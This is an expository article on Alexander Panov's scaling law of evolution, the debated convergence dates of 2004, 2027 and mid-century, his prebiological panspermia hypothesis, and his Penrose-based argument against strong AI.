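# Alexander Panov on the singularity of evolution and the search for extraterrestrial intelligence

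## Panov's scaling law and how it was calculated

Alexander D. Panov is a Russian physicist who studies cosmic rays at Moscow State University. In the mid-2000s he proposed that each stage between the major turning points of life and human history is shorter than the one before it by a factor of about 2.67. Stages that shrink at this rate have a finite total length, so the turning points converge on a date, which Panov calculated as 2004, give or take 15 years. He calls the rule the scaling law of evolution and the date the singularity of evolution, and he later applied both to the search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI).

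Panov calculated the date of the singularity of evolution from a list of past events, without assuming anything about future machines. This singularity differs from the technological singularity that Vernor Vinge and Ray Kurzweil made famous, in which AI surpasses humans and makes the future unpredictable.

### A cosmic-ray physicist in Big History

Moscow State University's *Сведения о научном руководителе диссертации Курганова Александра Андреевича*, a form about a dissertation supervisor, lists Panov as a leading researcher in the Laboratory of Galactic Cosmic Rays at the university's Skobeltsyn Institute of Nuclear Physics. Many of his recent papers report results from NUCLEON, a satellite experiment that measured the energies of protons and heavier nuclei arriving from space. The journal Physics-Uspekhi's page *Alexander D. Panov* lists a 2024 review of direct cosmic-ray observations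 and a 2001 article on quantum measurement. An older author page, *Panov, Alexander*, credits him with about 130 articles and also lists nuclear and surface physics among his fields.

Panov took up SETI in 2002, and it led him to study evolution. In his memorial essay *А. П. Назаретян и универсальная эволюция* (2019), he recalls reading a 2001 book on civilizational crises by the psychologist Akop Nazaretyan. Its ideas seemed so obvious afterwards that Panov felt like a complete idiot for having missed them.

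Panov found that a living system, or a society, sustains itself by acting on its surroundings, which degrades them and eventually brings on a crisis. The system then either moves to a more complex way of living or breaks down, and the solution usually comes from a form that already existed on the margins. In Panov's example, farming saved the hunters of the late Stone Age and much later produced the agricultural crisis of the late Middle Ages. He calls a turning point of this kind, where a crisis ends one stage and a new stage begins, a phase transition or biospheric revolution.

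Panov's scaling law is based on universal evolution, the view that cosmic, biological and social change form one continuous process. English-language authors call much the same field Big History. In *Introduction. Evolution and Singularity*, Panov, LePoire and colleagues divide the process into two "arms". In the first, after the Big Bang, matter organized itself more and more slowly, from quarks into protons, atoms, stars and planets. Change began to speed up once life appeared, and the scaling law covers only this second arm. In both arms, new structures take old ones as parts. A cell with a nucleus, for example, is a partnership of simpler cells.

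That introduction opens a volume of the yearbook *Evolution*, one of several Big History almanacs to which Panov contributes. In another article there, he and Felix Filatov consider whether odd numerical regularities in the genetic code are an accident or an artefact, according to Grinin and Korotayev's *Introduction. Megaevolution*. He also wrote a chapter on "invariants" of universal evolution for the Institute of Philosophy RAS's collection *Универсальный эволюционизм и глобальные проблемы*.

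Panov's only monograph is the Russian-language *Universal Evolution and the Problem of Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (2008), a 208-page paperback according to Moscow State University's *Books* catalogue. Pages 19 to 40 contain the scaling calculation, which Panov first presented at a Moscow astronomy seminar in November 2003, according to Korotayev's *Сингулярность XXI века в контексте Большой истории* (2018). Panov connects the two subjects of the monograph's title in *Post-singular Evolution and Post-singular Civilizations*, where he argues that a searcher has to know what an advanced civilization would look like, and that if the laws of evolution are general, Earth's record offers a way to work that out.

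The book is also on the reading list for Panov's SETI course at the university's physics faculty. The syllabus, *Проблема поиска внеземного разума*, sets out 34 hours of lectures. They begin with cosmology and universal evolution, continue through exoplanets and the Drake equation (which estimates how many civilizations might be sending signals), and end with the search for alien artefacts. Panov knew of no earlier course on the subject, in Russia or abroad.

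### Nineteen transitions

*Scaling law of the biological evolution* (Panov, 2005) treats the biosphere and human civilization as a single evolving system and bases its argument on a list of 19 transitions in that system, numbered from zero.

| No. | Transition | Date | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Origin of life | 4 billion years ago | Cells without nuclei |
| 1 | Neoproterozoic revolution | 1.5 billion years ago | Oxygen poisons older microbes; cells with nuclei spread |
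| 2 | Cambrian explosion | 570 million years ago | Modern animal groups appear |
| 3 | Reptile revolution | 235 million years ago | Reptiles dominate the land |
| 4 | Mammal revolution | 66 million years ago | Dinosaurs die out |
| 5 | Hominoid revolution | 24 million years ago | Apes diversify |
| 6 | Start of the Quaternary | 4–5 million years ago | Human lineage separates |
| 7 | Palaeolithic revolution | 1.5–2 million years ago | First stone tools |
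| 8 | Chelles period | 700,000 years ago | Fire |
| 9 | Acheulean period | 400,000 years ago | Standardized stone tools |
| 10 | Neanderthal culture | 100,000–150,000 years ago | Fine tools, burials |
| 11 | Upper Palaeolithic revolution | 40,000 years ago | Modern humans, art |
| 12 | Neolithic revolution | 9,000–12,000 years ago | Food production |
| 13 | Urban revolution | 4000–3000 BC | States, writing |
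| 14 | Axial Age | 750 BC | Empires, new philosophies |
| 15 | Middle Ages | AD 500 | Fall of the Western Roman Empire |
| 16 | Modern period | 1500 | Manufacture, printing |
| 17 | Steam and electricity | 1830 | Mechanized industry |
| 18 | Information revolution | 1950 | Information and service work predominate |

Panov used Nazaretyan's signs of a crisis and its resolution to choose candidate events. The biological dates come from the palaeontological literature. For dates in human history he followed the historian Igor Diakonov and the physicist Sergei Kapitza, who had both tried to survey a very long past from a single point of view. Panov concedes that no exact method exists for selecting such events and offers the list as a hypothesis for discussion. He adds that any date on it could move by up to 30 per cent of its distance from the present without harming the analysis.

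Korotayev (2018) points out in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications* that the Russian version gives ranges for several dates, such as 800–500 BC for the Axial Age, and adds a 19th transition, the collapse of the communist bloc in 1991. Small changes in the dates hardly matter, but adding or dropping an event matters more because it shifts the number of every later event by one.

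### From the list to a date

If a phase lasts 100 years and each later phase is shorter than the one before by a factor of 2.67, the next three last about 37, 14 and 5 years. However many phases follow, the whole series fits inside 160 years, because the terms of a shrinking geometric progression add up to a finite total. The sequence therefore approaches a limit date, t*, and never passes it.

Panov writes α (the acceleration factor) for the constant by which phases shrink. The time left before t* must then shrink by α at every transition as well. If T is the time left at transition 0, the time left at transition n is T divided by α n times over, and the date of transition n is

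tₙ = t* − T/αⁿ

Moving t* to the other side and taking logarithms to base ten gives

lg(t* − tₙ) = lg T − n lg α

which is the equation of a straight line. Plot the logarithm of each event's distance from t* against its number, and a perfect scaling law puts all the points on a line that drops by lg α at each step, or about 0.43 for a factor of 2.67.

Panov chose the values of the three unknowns, α, t* and T, that bring the formula closest to the 19 listed dates, and obtained α = 2.67 ± 0.15 and t* = 2004 ± 15. He finds it "funny" that α is so close to *e* (2.718), but draws no conclusion from it. The estimate of t* depends mainly on the recent events, because moving t* from 2004 to 2019 lengthens the time from the 1950 transition from 54 years to 69 but barely changes the 570 million years from the Cambrian explosion. The often-quoted date of 2027 comes from Korotayev's later refit of the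 list, not from Panov.

Panov credits earlier authors who came close to the result. Diakonov observed in 1994 that history since the Neolithic had accelerated in a way that implied a "singularity of history" in the near future, though he gave no factor. In 1996, the economic historian Graeme Snooks put the factor at 3 for the growth of life through genetic and technological change, and Kapitza put it at 2.5 to 3.0 for the human lineage over the past 4 to 5 million years. Panov ran the calculation across the full four billion years and gave error margins for both the factor and the date. In his paper, Panov calls the result the "Snooks-Panov Algorithm".

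Panov presents the formula as a description of a pattern and does not claim that it explains the pattern. He points to Snooks for an explanation, in whose theory the outputs of one way of life become the inputs of the next. The pattern cannot continue through t*, because transitions would have to come infinitely often there, so Panov calls the singularity a mathematical artefact. If the pattern is real, the formula implies that a law that has held for four billion years must give way to another at about that time.

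### How good is the fit?

As a rough illustration, if T is rounded to 4 billion years, the listed age of life, and α is kept at 2.67, the formula places transition 4, the rise of the mammals, about 79 million years before t*, compared with 66 million in the list. It places transition 18, the information revolution, 84 years before t*, compared with 54 in the list. The fit is worst for transition 12, the Neolithic revolution, which the formula places about 30,000 years before t*, compared with 9,000 to 12,000 in the list.

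These residuals differ from Panov's own because he fitted T along with the other two quantities. His backward extrapolation, described below, implies a T of roughly 3.3 billion years. With that value, the law gives 65 million years for the mammals and 69 years for the information revolution, both closer to the listed values. It gives 25,000 years for the Neolithic, which is still far off.

These discrepancies are hard to see on Panov's graph because its axis is logarithmic. Equal ratios take up equal space, so the step from 10 years to 100 is as tall as the step from 1 billion to 10 billion. The axis spans nine of these tenfold steps. An error by a factor of three covers about half a step, or about 5 per cent of the graph's height, and a 30 per cent change in a date is barely visible. In the rounded example, the error for the Neolithic is nearly 20,000 years, which is longer than the whole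 history of farming.

The logarithmic axis suits a claim about ratios. The 19 points stay near one line across eight powers of ten, which shows a steep and fairly regular acceleration. The points are much weaker evidence that the formula can date any particular event.

### Backwards to the origin of life

Panov warns that a description of this kind "can not be used for any serious prediction" about the far future, or for reconstructing the very distant past. He then extends it one step back, before the first entry on the list, and calls the result a hypothesis.

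Panov reasons that more highly organized systems have evolved faster. Prebiological chemistry, in which simple compounds gave rise to the first living things, was less organized than any cell, so it should have been slower than the slowest phase of life. If it belongs to the same progression, its length can be estimated in two ways. The first phase of life lasted 2.5 billion years, from 4 billion to 1.5 billion years ago, and multiplying that by 2.67 gives 6.7 billion. Extending the fitted line directly gives 5.5 billion. Panov settles on 5 to 7 billion years.

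Earth had far less time than that. Panov, relying on a 1998 paper by the chemist Leslie Orgel, puts it at less than 0.2 billion years, between about 4.1 and 3.9 billion years ago. The straight line on the graph suddenly bends into what Panov calls a "hockey stick".

Panov concludes that the slow chemistry happened elsewhere, on planets of much older stars, and that life reached Earth by panspermia, the transfer of living material through space. If six billion years of chemistry preceded four billion years of life, the chemistry began about 10 billion years ago. The disc of the Galaxy formed at roughly that time, with the first stars rich enough in heavy elements to have Earthlike planets.

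*Является ли гипотеза панспермии только переносом вопроса о происхождении жизни* (Panov, 2014) describes how meteorite impacts knock pieces of rock off a planet, some of which end up inside loose comet nuclei that shield them from radiation. When another star passes close by, its planets pick up the "infection" and become sources too. The infection spreads at about 30 kilometres per second, the speed at which stars drift relative to one another. Panov argues that if living cells can survive this journey, sturdier prebiological molecules can too.

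At that speed a wave covers only about 30,000 light years in 300 million years, but the inner Galaxy rotates faster than the outer parts, which spreads the infected region around the disc. *Prebiological Panspermia and the Hypothesis of the Self-Consistent Galaxy Origin of Life* (Panov, 2017) presents a simulation in which the wave fills 70 per cent of the Galaxy in about 300 million years. The 2005 paper had estimated 200 million years from the rotation alone.

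Either figure is far smaller than six billion years, and Panov's hypothesis depends on that difference. Whenever a better self-sustaining chemical system appears on one planet, it spreads to the others and displaces its rivals before they can develop much further on their own. Life then begins almost simultaneously on every suitable planet, in something like a phase transition of the whole Galaxy. After that, it never again arises from scratch, because life from other planets always arrives first.

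Sharing material between planets would also speed up the origin of life. With around a billion planets taking part, a lucky step is about a billion times more likely to happen somewhere among them than on any single one, a point Panov credits to G. A. Skorobogatov. This is hard to reconcile with the 2005 argument, in which the Galaxy needed its entire early history to produce life and the match with the age of the disc counted in the idea's favour. A six-billion-year process that runs a billion times faster should have finished soon after planets began to exchange material. Panov (2011), in *Prebiological Panspermia and the Hypothesis of the Self-consistent Galaxy Origin of Life*, had already raised the figure for an isolated planet to about 10 billion years, and the 2014 article adds "or more". A large enough figure would reduce the difficulty, but it would no longer come from the scaling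 law.

### Testing the idea

The hypothesis clearly predicts that life everywhere in the Galaxy should share one chemical basis and one chirality, or molecular handedness. Many organic molecules exist in two mirror-image forms, and life on Earth builds its proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids. Finding life that used right-handed ones on an Earthlike planet of another star would be strong evidence against Panov's hypothesis. Finding the same handedness would be only weak evidence for it, since life that originated independently could match ours by chance. A shared genetic code would be far stronger evidence.

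Even that would not settle the matter, because a proposal by V. A. Mazur, discussed in the 2014 article, also predicts a single chemical basis for life throughout the Galaxy. Mazur proposes that the universe is vast enough for a first living molecule to have assembled somewhere by pure chance. Life on Mars would be a poor test, because rocks travel between neighbouring planets anyway. Panov also allows that life might have a different chemistry on worlds with conditions very unlike Earth's, so finding such life there would not refute his hypothesis.

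The main rival view is that prebiological chemistry was fast. The geochemist Erik Galimov, whom Panov cites, also treated prebiological and biological evolution as one continuous process, but thought the prebiological part might have taken only a few million years. Panov's long timescale therefore depends on a further assumption beyond continuity, that chemistry accelerated by the same rule as the biosphere. All the evidence for that rule comes from after life began.

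Two Russian biologists raised more general objections in 2013, in comments on another author's case for panspermia. A. V. Markov noted that Earth is the only place where anyone has found life, so the simplest assumption is that life started here. Panov replies that simplicity is an unreliable guide, since Mazur's pure chance needs even fewer assumptions and few would prefer it for that reason. N. N. Iordansky objected that panspermia only moves the problem somewhere else. Panov has the stronger argument on this point, because chemical advances spreading between planets across the Galaxy would be a different mechanism from development on a single planet, though this doesn't establish whether such spreading ever took place.

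Newer evidence on the age of life has not removed the puzzle. The oldest fossils that most palaeontologists accept, layered microbial structures in Western Australia, are about 3.5 billion years old, and researchers still dispute older traces. Genetic estimates go back further. *The nature of the last universal common ancestor and its impact on the early Earth system* (Moody et al., 2024) puts the common ancestor of all present life at about 4.2 billion years ago, before Orgel's window begins. But Earth is only about 4.5 billion years old, so five billion years of chemistry could not have taken place here before the first cells, whatever their date. The five-billion-year figure is the weak point. As Panov says, nobody can yet derive the true figure from first principles or from experiment, and a laboratory route from simple compounds to a self-copying molecule would test it more directly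 than any fossil.

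## What the convergence date means: 2004, 2027 or mid-century

Panov calculated that the singularity of evolution fell in 2004. Other writers on Big History give 2027 or the middle of the century, and often credit those dates to Panov. The 2027 date comes from Andrey Korotayev, a Moscow historian of long-run social change who refitted Panov's list in 2018. The mid-century date comes from Akop Nazaretyan, the psychologist whose book on crises had greatly impressed Panov. The three also disagree about what happens at the date, and it is not obvious that a list like Panov's can yield a date at all.

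### From intervals to a rate

Panov numbered the transitions and fitted their dates to the numbers. Korotayev dropped the numbering and turned each interval into a rate, a step he credits to graphs that Panov showed in 2003. He puts the steam-and-electricity transition at 1835, for example, and the next one came in 1950, so the rate for 1835 is one transition per 115 years, or about 0.009 a year. The 1991 event from Panov's Russian list serves only to supply a rate for 1950. Korotayev then looked for the date t* and the curve

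y = C/(t* − t)^β

that came closest to all the rates. Here y is the number of transitions per year at time t, C sets the height of the curve, and β controls how steeply it rises. When β is 1, the curve is a simple hyperbola.

He repeated the exercise on a list of 27 "canonical milestones", from the origin of the Milky Way to the internet, which Theodore Modis compiled and Ray Kurzweil used in 2005. For comparison, the last row of the table shows what Panov's own progression implies.

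| Series | t* | C | β | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panov's list, Korotayev's fit | 2027 | 1.886 | 1.01 | 0.9991 |
| Modis–Kurzweil list, Korotayev's fit | 2029 | 2.054 | 1.003 | 0.9989 |
| Panov's own progression | 2004 | 1.60 | 1 | – |

R² is the share of the variation that a curve accounts for, so both fits look nearly perfect. In the formula, the rate is roughly two divided by the number of years left, which gives one transition per century when 200 years remain and one per millennium when 2,000 remain. Kurzweil had called this acceleration exponential, but Korotayev found that an exponential curve accounts for only 28 per cent of the variation in the Modis–Kurzweil rates. An exponential curve also has no singularity, because it never becomes infinite at a finite date.

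Panov's progression already contains the hyperbola, though. If x years remain at one transition, x/α remain at the next, so the interval between them is x(1 − 1/α). One divided by that interval is the rate:

y = [α/(α − 1)]/x

With Panov's factor of 2.67, C is 1.60 and β is exactly 1. Any list whose stages shrink by a steady factor must give a β close to 1, though Korotayev was especially impressed that both lists did. His own appendix derives the hyperbola from Panov's formula.

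The gap between 1.60 and 1.886 comes mostly from the extra hundredth in β, which matters over billions of years. That hundredth lowers the effective value of C to about 1.8 for 1950 and 1.5 for the origin of life. The Modis–Kurzweil value of about 2 is a real difference. Modis divided the past into more stages, so each is shorter than the one before by a factor of about 2. C therefore depends on how finely the compiler of a list divides history.

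### Why the date moves

Panov's date depends on how the events are numbered. In Korotayev's method, each point depends only on two neighbouring dates, and the interval from 1950 to 1991 directly affects the result. As in Panov's fit, the last few entries largely determine t*.

A rough calculation shows that those entries fix the date only loosely. If each stage is shorter than the last by a factor of 2.67, any single interval gives an end date for the series. The interval from 1950 to 1991 gives 2016, 1830 to 1950 gives 2022, and 1500 to 1830 gives 2028. The thousand years from the fall of Rome to 1500 give 2099, and the interval before that, starting with the Axial Age, gives 1248. The 23 years between Panov's date and Korotayev's are small compared with this spread. Panov's error margin runs from 1989 to 2019, so 2027 falls just outside it, and Korotayev gives 2027 without a margin.

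The date also depends on the period chosen. Korotayev's 2017 slides, *The 21st Century Singularity and Mathematical Modeling of the Planetary History*, use Panov's formula and give 2004 for the whole history of life but 2064 for human history since the Middle Palaeolithic. A least-squares check on the logarithms of the nine dates from the Neanderthal transition to 1950, with midpoints for the ranges, gives about 2037 instead. But 2064 fits those dates almost as well and 2004 is only slightly worse, so nine events of this kind aren't enough to distinguish between the three dates.

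### Does the list produce the curve?

If someone in the year 2000 picks notable events from about 2 billion years ago, 1 billion, 500 million, and so on down to a few decades, those events are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale of time before the present. By the algebra above, they form a hyperbola that converges on the year 2000, whatever the events are. People can produce such a list without intending to, because records of the recent past are richer and recent changes look more important to the people living with them.

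The high R² doesn't help much, because both quantities in the fit are calculated from the same dates. The interval after a transition is always some fraction of the time left before t*. In Panov's list, with t* at 2027, that fraction runs from about 38 to 80 per cent. Even if it varied at random between 10 and 100 per cent, R² would still be about 0.98, because the time left covers nearly eight powers of ten and the scatter covers only one. The fit does rule out events evenly spaced in years or bunched in one geological era, but it is a weak test of any more specific pattern.

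Korotayev writes that he has "lots of complaints" about how Panov and Modis selected, described and dated their events, and that he took the calculations seriously only after he saw the two fits agree. He stresses that the lists are independent. Modis used eleven sources, all in English, and Panov used thirty, 27 of them in Russian, and they shared none. Only the origin of life has more or less the same name and date on both lists, and the lists have little in common between the Cambrian explosion and the appearance of modern humans.

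The weak overlap shows that neither author copied the other, but they may still have shared a habit of selection, since both were looking back from about 2000. It also arguably counts against Korotayev. If the history of life had a fixed series of revolutions, two careful compilers ought to find many of the same ones. Picking events at logarithmic intervals, however, would produce different events on the same curve.

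Korotayev (2020), in *How Singular Is the Twenty-First-Century Singularity?*, examines the problem using the Weber–Fechner law, a rule in psychology by which sensation grows with the logarithm of a stimulus. Applied to the past, the law would make people more likely to count a recent change as a major transition than an equally large remote one. Korotayev concedes that this effect can produce a hyperbolic series, but concludes that real acceleration is the main explanation for these two series. Akaev, Ilyin and Korotayev (2025), in *The world is on the edge of the era of technological singularity*, say that when the effect acts on a badly chosen list of transitions, the convergence date can be wrong by decades, centuries or even millennia.

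That may be true of careless lists, but careful ones are still open to the objection. If the objection is right, the calculated date should fall close to the compiler's own lifetime. In November 2003 Panov presented a date of 2004. In 1909 the American historian Henry Adams tried a similar calculation and got 1921, although another version gave 2025. A better test would be to fix the rule for choosing events before looking at their dates, and then see whether the same curve appears.

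### Population as an outside check

World population offers something that nobody picked from a list. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues showed in *Science* that population since AD 1 had followed a hyperbola of the same type, with β at 0.99 and t* at 2026.87, or Friday 13 November 2026. In Korotayev's rounded version, population in millions is

N = 215,000/(2027 − t)

For 1970 this formula gives 3.8 billion, close to the actual 3.7 billion. For the middle of 2026 it gives 430 billion, while United Nations projections put the population at about 8.3 billion. Population had fallen below the curve decades before von Foerster's date. Korotayev says the paper's point was that the old pattern had to end, not that population would become infinite. The pattern began to end within a few years of the paper's publication. Annual growth peaked at 2.2 per cent in 1962–63 and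 has since fallen by more than half, according to Akaev and colleagues.

Alexey Fomin proposed a link between this curve and Panov's. More people means more potential inventors, and new technology lets the Earth support more people, so population and technology speed each other up. If a revolution comes each time population has grown by a factor of α, the revolutions form Panov's progression, because on a hyperbola the time left shrinks by the same factor. Fomin found that population grew between revolutions by a factor of about 2.5 to 2.8, close to Panov's 2.67. Korotayev (2022) adds in a lecture that Panov mentions major technological breakthroughs in his descriptions of seven of eight revolutions.

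The mechanism also predicts the height of the curve, C, which should be 1/ln α, or about 1.02. The fitted value is 1.886, but much of the gap disappears if each rate is assigned to the middle of its interval instead of the start, which brings C down to about 1.1 for Panov's factor.

This is Korotayev's best answer to the objection, because it offers a plausible cause and brings in another quantity, though one less independent than it seems. Once population follows a hyperbola towards 2027, it will grow by a factor of 2.67 between any two dates if the time left until 2027 shrinks by that factor, whether or not the events on those dates had anything to do with inventors. The match therefore follows from two facts already known and adds no new one. Inventors also cannot explain the Cambrian explosion or the rise of the mammals. Fomin's mathematics allows for "evolutionary units" other than people,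 but the population figures cover only the human part of the list.

### What is supposed to happen at t*

The names for the event imply different views of what it is and who deserves credit for it. In his 2017 slides, Korotayev calls Panov's 2004 result the "Panov–Diakonov singularity", partly after the historian Diakonov, who had sensed an approaching limit in 1994. "Vinge–Panov singularity" links it to Vernor Vinge's separate idea about AI. "Snooks–Panov vertical" refers to the steep end of the curve and also credits Graeme Snooks, although Korotayev points out that Snooks never calculated a singularity.

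Panov's own reading requires the fewest assumptions. He calls t* a "crisis of crises" because the law that held through every earlier crisis must itself end there. This argument works equally well for 2004 and 2027, and it leaves open what comes next. Krupkin (2026), in *On the Next Stage of Earth's Macroevolution*, reasons similarly. He accepts Korotayev's formula but says that an infinity only marks where a model stops applying and should prompt a search for what the model left out. But if the curve results from how people choose events, there may be no law to end.

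Nazaretyan (2013), in *Середина XXI века: загадка сингулярности*, wrote that the curve "may" turn vertical around the middle of the century, and described three paths history could then take. Civilization and the biosphere could decay until Earth resembled the Moon. They could stall at their present complexity, which he thought would only postpone the decay. Or intelligence could break through to a new level and become a force on a cosmic scale. Nazaretyan argued that the same three paths had been open at earlier turning points, and that people are here to discuss them only because Earth took the upward path each time. Past success is therefore no evidence that the next crisis will end well, whatever its exact date.

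Korotayev disputes Nazaretyan's account of the date. In *Mega-History and the Twenty-First Century Singularity Puzzle*, Nazaretyan (2017) dropped the "may" and wrote that researchers, among whom he had named Snooks, Panov and Kurzweil, had reached a "unanimous" result for mid-century. Korotayev objects that Snooks made no such extrapolation, that Kurzweil thought the curve was exponential, and that Panov's answer was 2004. He adds that Nazaretyan missed Panov's soon turning to the study of a slowdown in science and technology. Korotayev (2025) repeats the criticism in *The 21st Century Singularity in the Big History Perspective*, published after Nazaretyan's death in 2019.

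The charge is correct about Panov's date. The 2064 date in Korotayev's own slides shows that a fit to human history can give a date in the second half of the century, but Nazaretyan's article cites no such fit. Even so, Dobrolyubov, who usefully separates the technological, demographic and evolutionary singularities, repeats the claim, citing Nazaretyan for the view that estimates agree on the first half or middle of the century.

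Korotayev reads t* as an inflection point, after which change continues but slows down. Population followed the same type of law with almost the same t*, but it stopped following the curve in the early 1970s, half a century before t*. He infers that the rate of transitions has also left its curve, and cites studies that find slower economic and technological growth since then. Modis had earlier put the peak rate of change at about 2000, and Sergey Grinchenko had calculated a singularity in 1981 with deceleration afterwards. Malkov (2020), in *About the Singularity in Biological and Social Evolution*, offers a reason to expect a slowdown. An innovation opens a new niche, growth turns hyperbolic while the niche fills, and then it levels off, so t* marks the end of a transition. LePoire, in *Tickling the Dragon's Tail of Complexity*, expects progress to continue at a pace that societies can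 absorb more easily.

The argument is weakest in the step from population to transitions. Fomin's mechanism should connect the two, but it gives two different answers once population stops growing hyperbolically. If each revolution needs population to grow by a factor of 2.67, then the next one after 1991, when there were about 5.4 billion people, needs more than 14 billion. United Nations projections peak at a little over 10 billion, so that revolution would never happen. If instead the rate of revolutions is proportional to the number of people, 8.3 billion people would produce one about every 25 years, and the rate would keep rising until population peaked. Korotayev's claim matches neither result, since it falls between a complete halt and a rate that is still rising.

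The list of transitions can't settle the matter either. With t* at 2027 and Panov's factor, the old law predicted further transitions in about 2013, 2022 and 2025. Someone determined to continue the list could probably find a candidate for each date, but believers in the slowdown could reject all three.

Akaev and colleagues now expect the overall pace of evolution to slow, but they also consider human-level AI by 2027–2029 almost certain, partly because forecasts for it match the two fitted dates. They expect 15 to 20 years in which humanity either advances together with its machines or declines. The match is poor evidence for the AI forecast, since nothing in either list measures progress towards human-level AI. In 2018, Korotayev was more cautious about dates. He thought that Panov's list and von Foerster's formula followed the same law for a reason, but that their shared date of 2027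 was largely a coincidence.

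## Panov's case against strong AI

In October 2018, in *Перспективы искусственного интеллекта и теорема Пенроуза. Часть I*, Panov warned an audience not to confuse the singularity of evolution with the technological singularity. He did not read his curve as a forecast about machines, and he saw no sign that anyone could build strong AI, meaning AI that exceeds human intelligence in every respect, in the foreseeable future.

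Panov had been making this case for several years. He presented an early version to an association of futurologists, with slides dated 29 January 2012. The slides include a speed for the Titan supercomputer that came out only in November 2012, so January 2013 is a more likely date. The fullest version is his article in the journal *Метафизика* (2013), which appeared after a Moscow round table where he spoke and the physicist Roger Penrose responded.

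### Two kinds of singularity

Panov treats the word "singularity" in "technological singularity" as a metaphor for a crisis in which machines improve themselves too fast for people to follow. Unlike the singularity of evolution, the technological singularity involves no curve that becomes infinite.

The British mathematician I. J. Good described the mechanism in 1965 and called it an "intelligence explosion". A machine better than people at all intellectual work would also be better at designing machines, so it could build a still better one, and so on. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, expected the event between 2005 and 2030. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor, expected it in 2045.

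Panov argues mainly with Kurzweil, because Kurzweil offered a calculation. In Panov's account, Kurzweil expects strong AI to arrive once a $1,000 computer can outpace all human brains combined. Kurzweil put one brain at about 10¹⁶ operations a second, which makes 10²⁶ for ten billion people. A $1,000 computer would reach that speed in about 2045 under Moore's law, by which computing power doubles every 18 months to two years.

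Panov's definition of strong AI is just as demanding. The machine must at least match the best that humanity as a whole can do on every measure. He had never seen anyone state this requirement so bluntly, but he thought believers in the technological singularity assumed it.

### Computing power without a method

Panov's favourite example of a failed forecast came from the astronomer Iosif Shklovsky, a pioneer of SETI. Shklovsky wrote that computers had improved a millionfold in 15 years, and that they would surpass the human mind "in the main parameters" after improving some tens of thousands of times more. Panov dates the passage to 1975 in his slides. In his article he attributes it to a 1965 book but writes that almost 40 years have passed since then, which fits 1975 better. By 2018 the fastest computers had become ten billion times faster, going from 10⁷ to 10¹⁷ operations a second, and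 Panov asked where the machines with superior minds were.

Panov answered that builders also need to know how to make a mind, and that software has no Moore's law. He argued that "extrapolating zero into any future gives zero," and gave examples of slow progress in software. The algebra program Maxima still used a core from 1972, and Microsoft Word had run on Windows since 1989 without becoming an automated secretary. In 2018 he said that machine translation had barely improved since the early 1990s.

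The translation example, which Panov had carried over from the early talk, was out of date by then. Google began moving its translation service to neural networks in 2016, with a large gain in quality. In 2017 its researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and tested it on translation. Panov did soften another claim. In the early slides he described AI as stagnant and its methods as inadequate in principle. In 2018 he added deep learning and reinforcement learning to the list of methods and called them only "possibly" inadequate.

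Panov also simplified Kurzweil's position. Kurzweil's 2005 book has a chapter on software, which Kurzweil expected to get by reverse-engineering the brain. Panov's better reply to that uses the example of a worm.

The hermaphrodite of the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has 302 neurons. Biologists have mapped and named every one, and any computer is fast enough to simulate so few. Yet in 2018, after more than two decades of attempts, Panov could point only to simulations of how the worm's body moves, not of how it feeds, mates, learns or sleeps. The wiring map leaves out the strength of the connections between neurons, which researchers had been unable to measure. A simulated nervous system also needs a body to control, and the body needs surroundings, so one team had to model the fluid in which the worm swims. Panov argued that the surroundings of a human brain are the whole universe.

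Stephen Hawking took the opposite view in a debate with Penrose in the 1990s, saying he hoped nobody doubted that a powerful modern computer could model a worm's brain. The philosopher David Dubrovsky recounts the debate in *Критический анализ теории сознания Пенроуза–Хамероффа. Часть 1*. The record up to 2018 supports Panov on how hard this is in practice, but missing measurements are not evidence that it is impossible. The worm example is also an argument only against copying a brain. Panov treated programs that work in their own way as a separate route, and his only evidence against that route was the examples of slow progress.

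### How fast is a brain?

Kurzweil's figure for the brain assumes that all its computing takes place in signals between neurons:

10¹¹ neurons × 10³ synapses × 10² signals a second = 10¹⁶ operations a second

Panov objects that this assigns no computing to slower processes, such as the growth and loss of synapses, which matter for learning. He thinks individual cells may process information too. Slime moulds have no neurons, but when experimenters exposed one to dry air at regular intervals, it began to slow down before the next dry spell was due. A crayfish stretch receptor, a single neuron with no synaptic links to others, can also learn and retain what it has learned for several hours.

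If cells compute, Panov's candidate for the hardware is the microtubule, a hollow protein tube that forms part of a cell's internal skeleton. Its building block, tubulin, can take two shapes, like a bit that is 0 or 1. With about 10⁸ tubulins in each neuron, switching at the highest frequency that researchers had reported for microtubules, the sum becomes:

10¹¹ neurons × 10⁸ tubulins × 10⁷ changes a second = 10²⁶ operations a second

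One brain would then equal Kurzweil's figure for all humanity. Panov offers this as a possibility and says that nobody has proved it.

The larger number counts how often molecules might change shape. It is a computing speed only if the cell uses those changes to process information, and the slime mould and crayfish examples don't show that microtubules do this. Even if it were a computing speed, it would only delay Kurzweil's date by about 50 to 66 years, because a factor of 10¹⁰ takes about 33 doublings under Moore's law.

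### Penrose's argument from Gödel's theorem

Panov relied most on an argument that would hold no matter how fast computers became. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that any consistent system of axioms containing arithmetic has a statement it can neither prove nor refute. Penrose applied a version of this theorem to computers.

Suppose C(q, n) is computation number q applied to the number n, and procedure A looks for computations that never stop. When A(q, n) stops, it has established that C(q, n) runs for ever. Now give A the same number twice. A(n, n) depends on one number, so it is itself one of the numbered computations, say number k. Setting n to k gives

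A(k, k) = C(k, k)

A(k, k) and C(k, k) are the same computation. If A(k, k) stopped, C(k, k) would have to run for ever, which is a contradiction, so the computation never stops. Anyone who trusts A and follows the proof can see this, but A can never establish it.

In *Перспективы искусственного интеллекта и теорема Пенроуза. Часть 2*, Panov (2018) presents the rest of the argument as a proof by contradiction. He starts by assuming that an ordinary computer has every intellectual ability of humanity. A mathematician can use the theorem to construct a true statement that the computer cannot verify. The mathematician therefore has an ability that the computer lacks, which contradicts the assumption. Panov insists that this is a theorem and no more Penrose's "opinion" than Pythagoras's theorem is the opinion of Pythagoras.

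The proof assumes that the computer is sound, which means that it gives right answers or none. It also assumes that the computer can analyse whether other programs stop, and that the mathematician knows the computer's program. Panov defends the last premise by arguing that a classical machine can be measured completely, so its program can always be known in principle.

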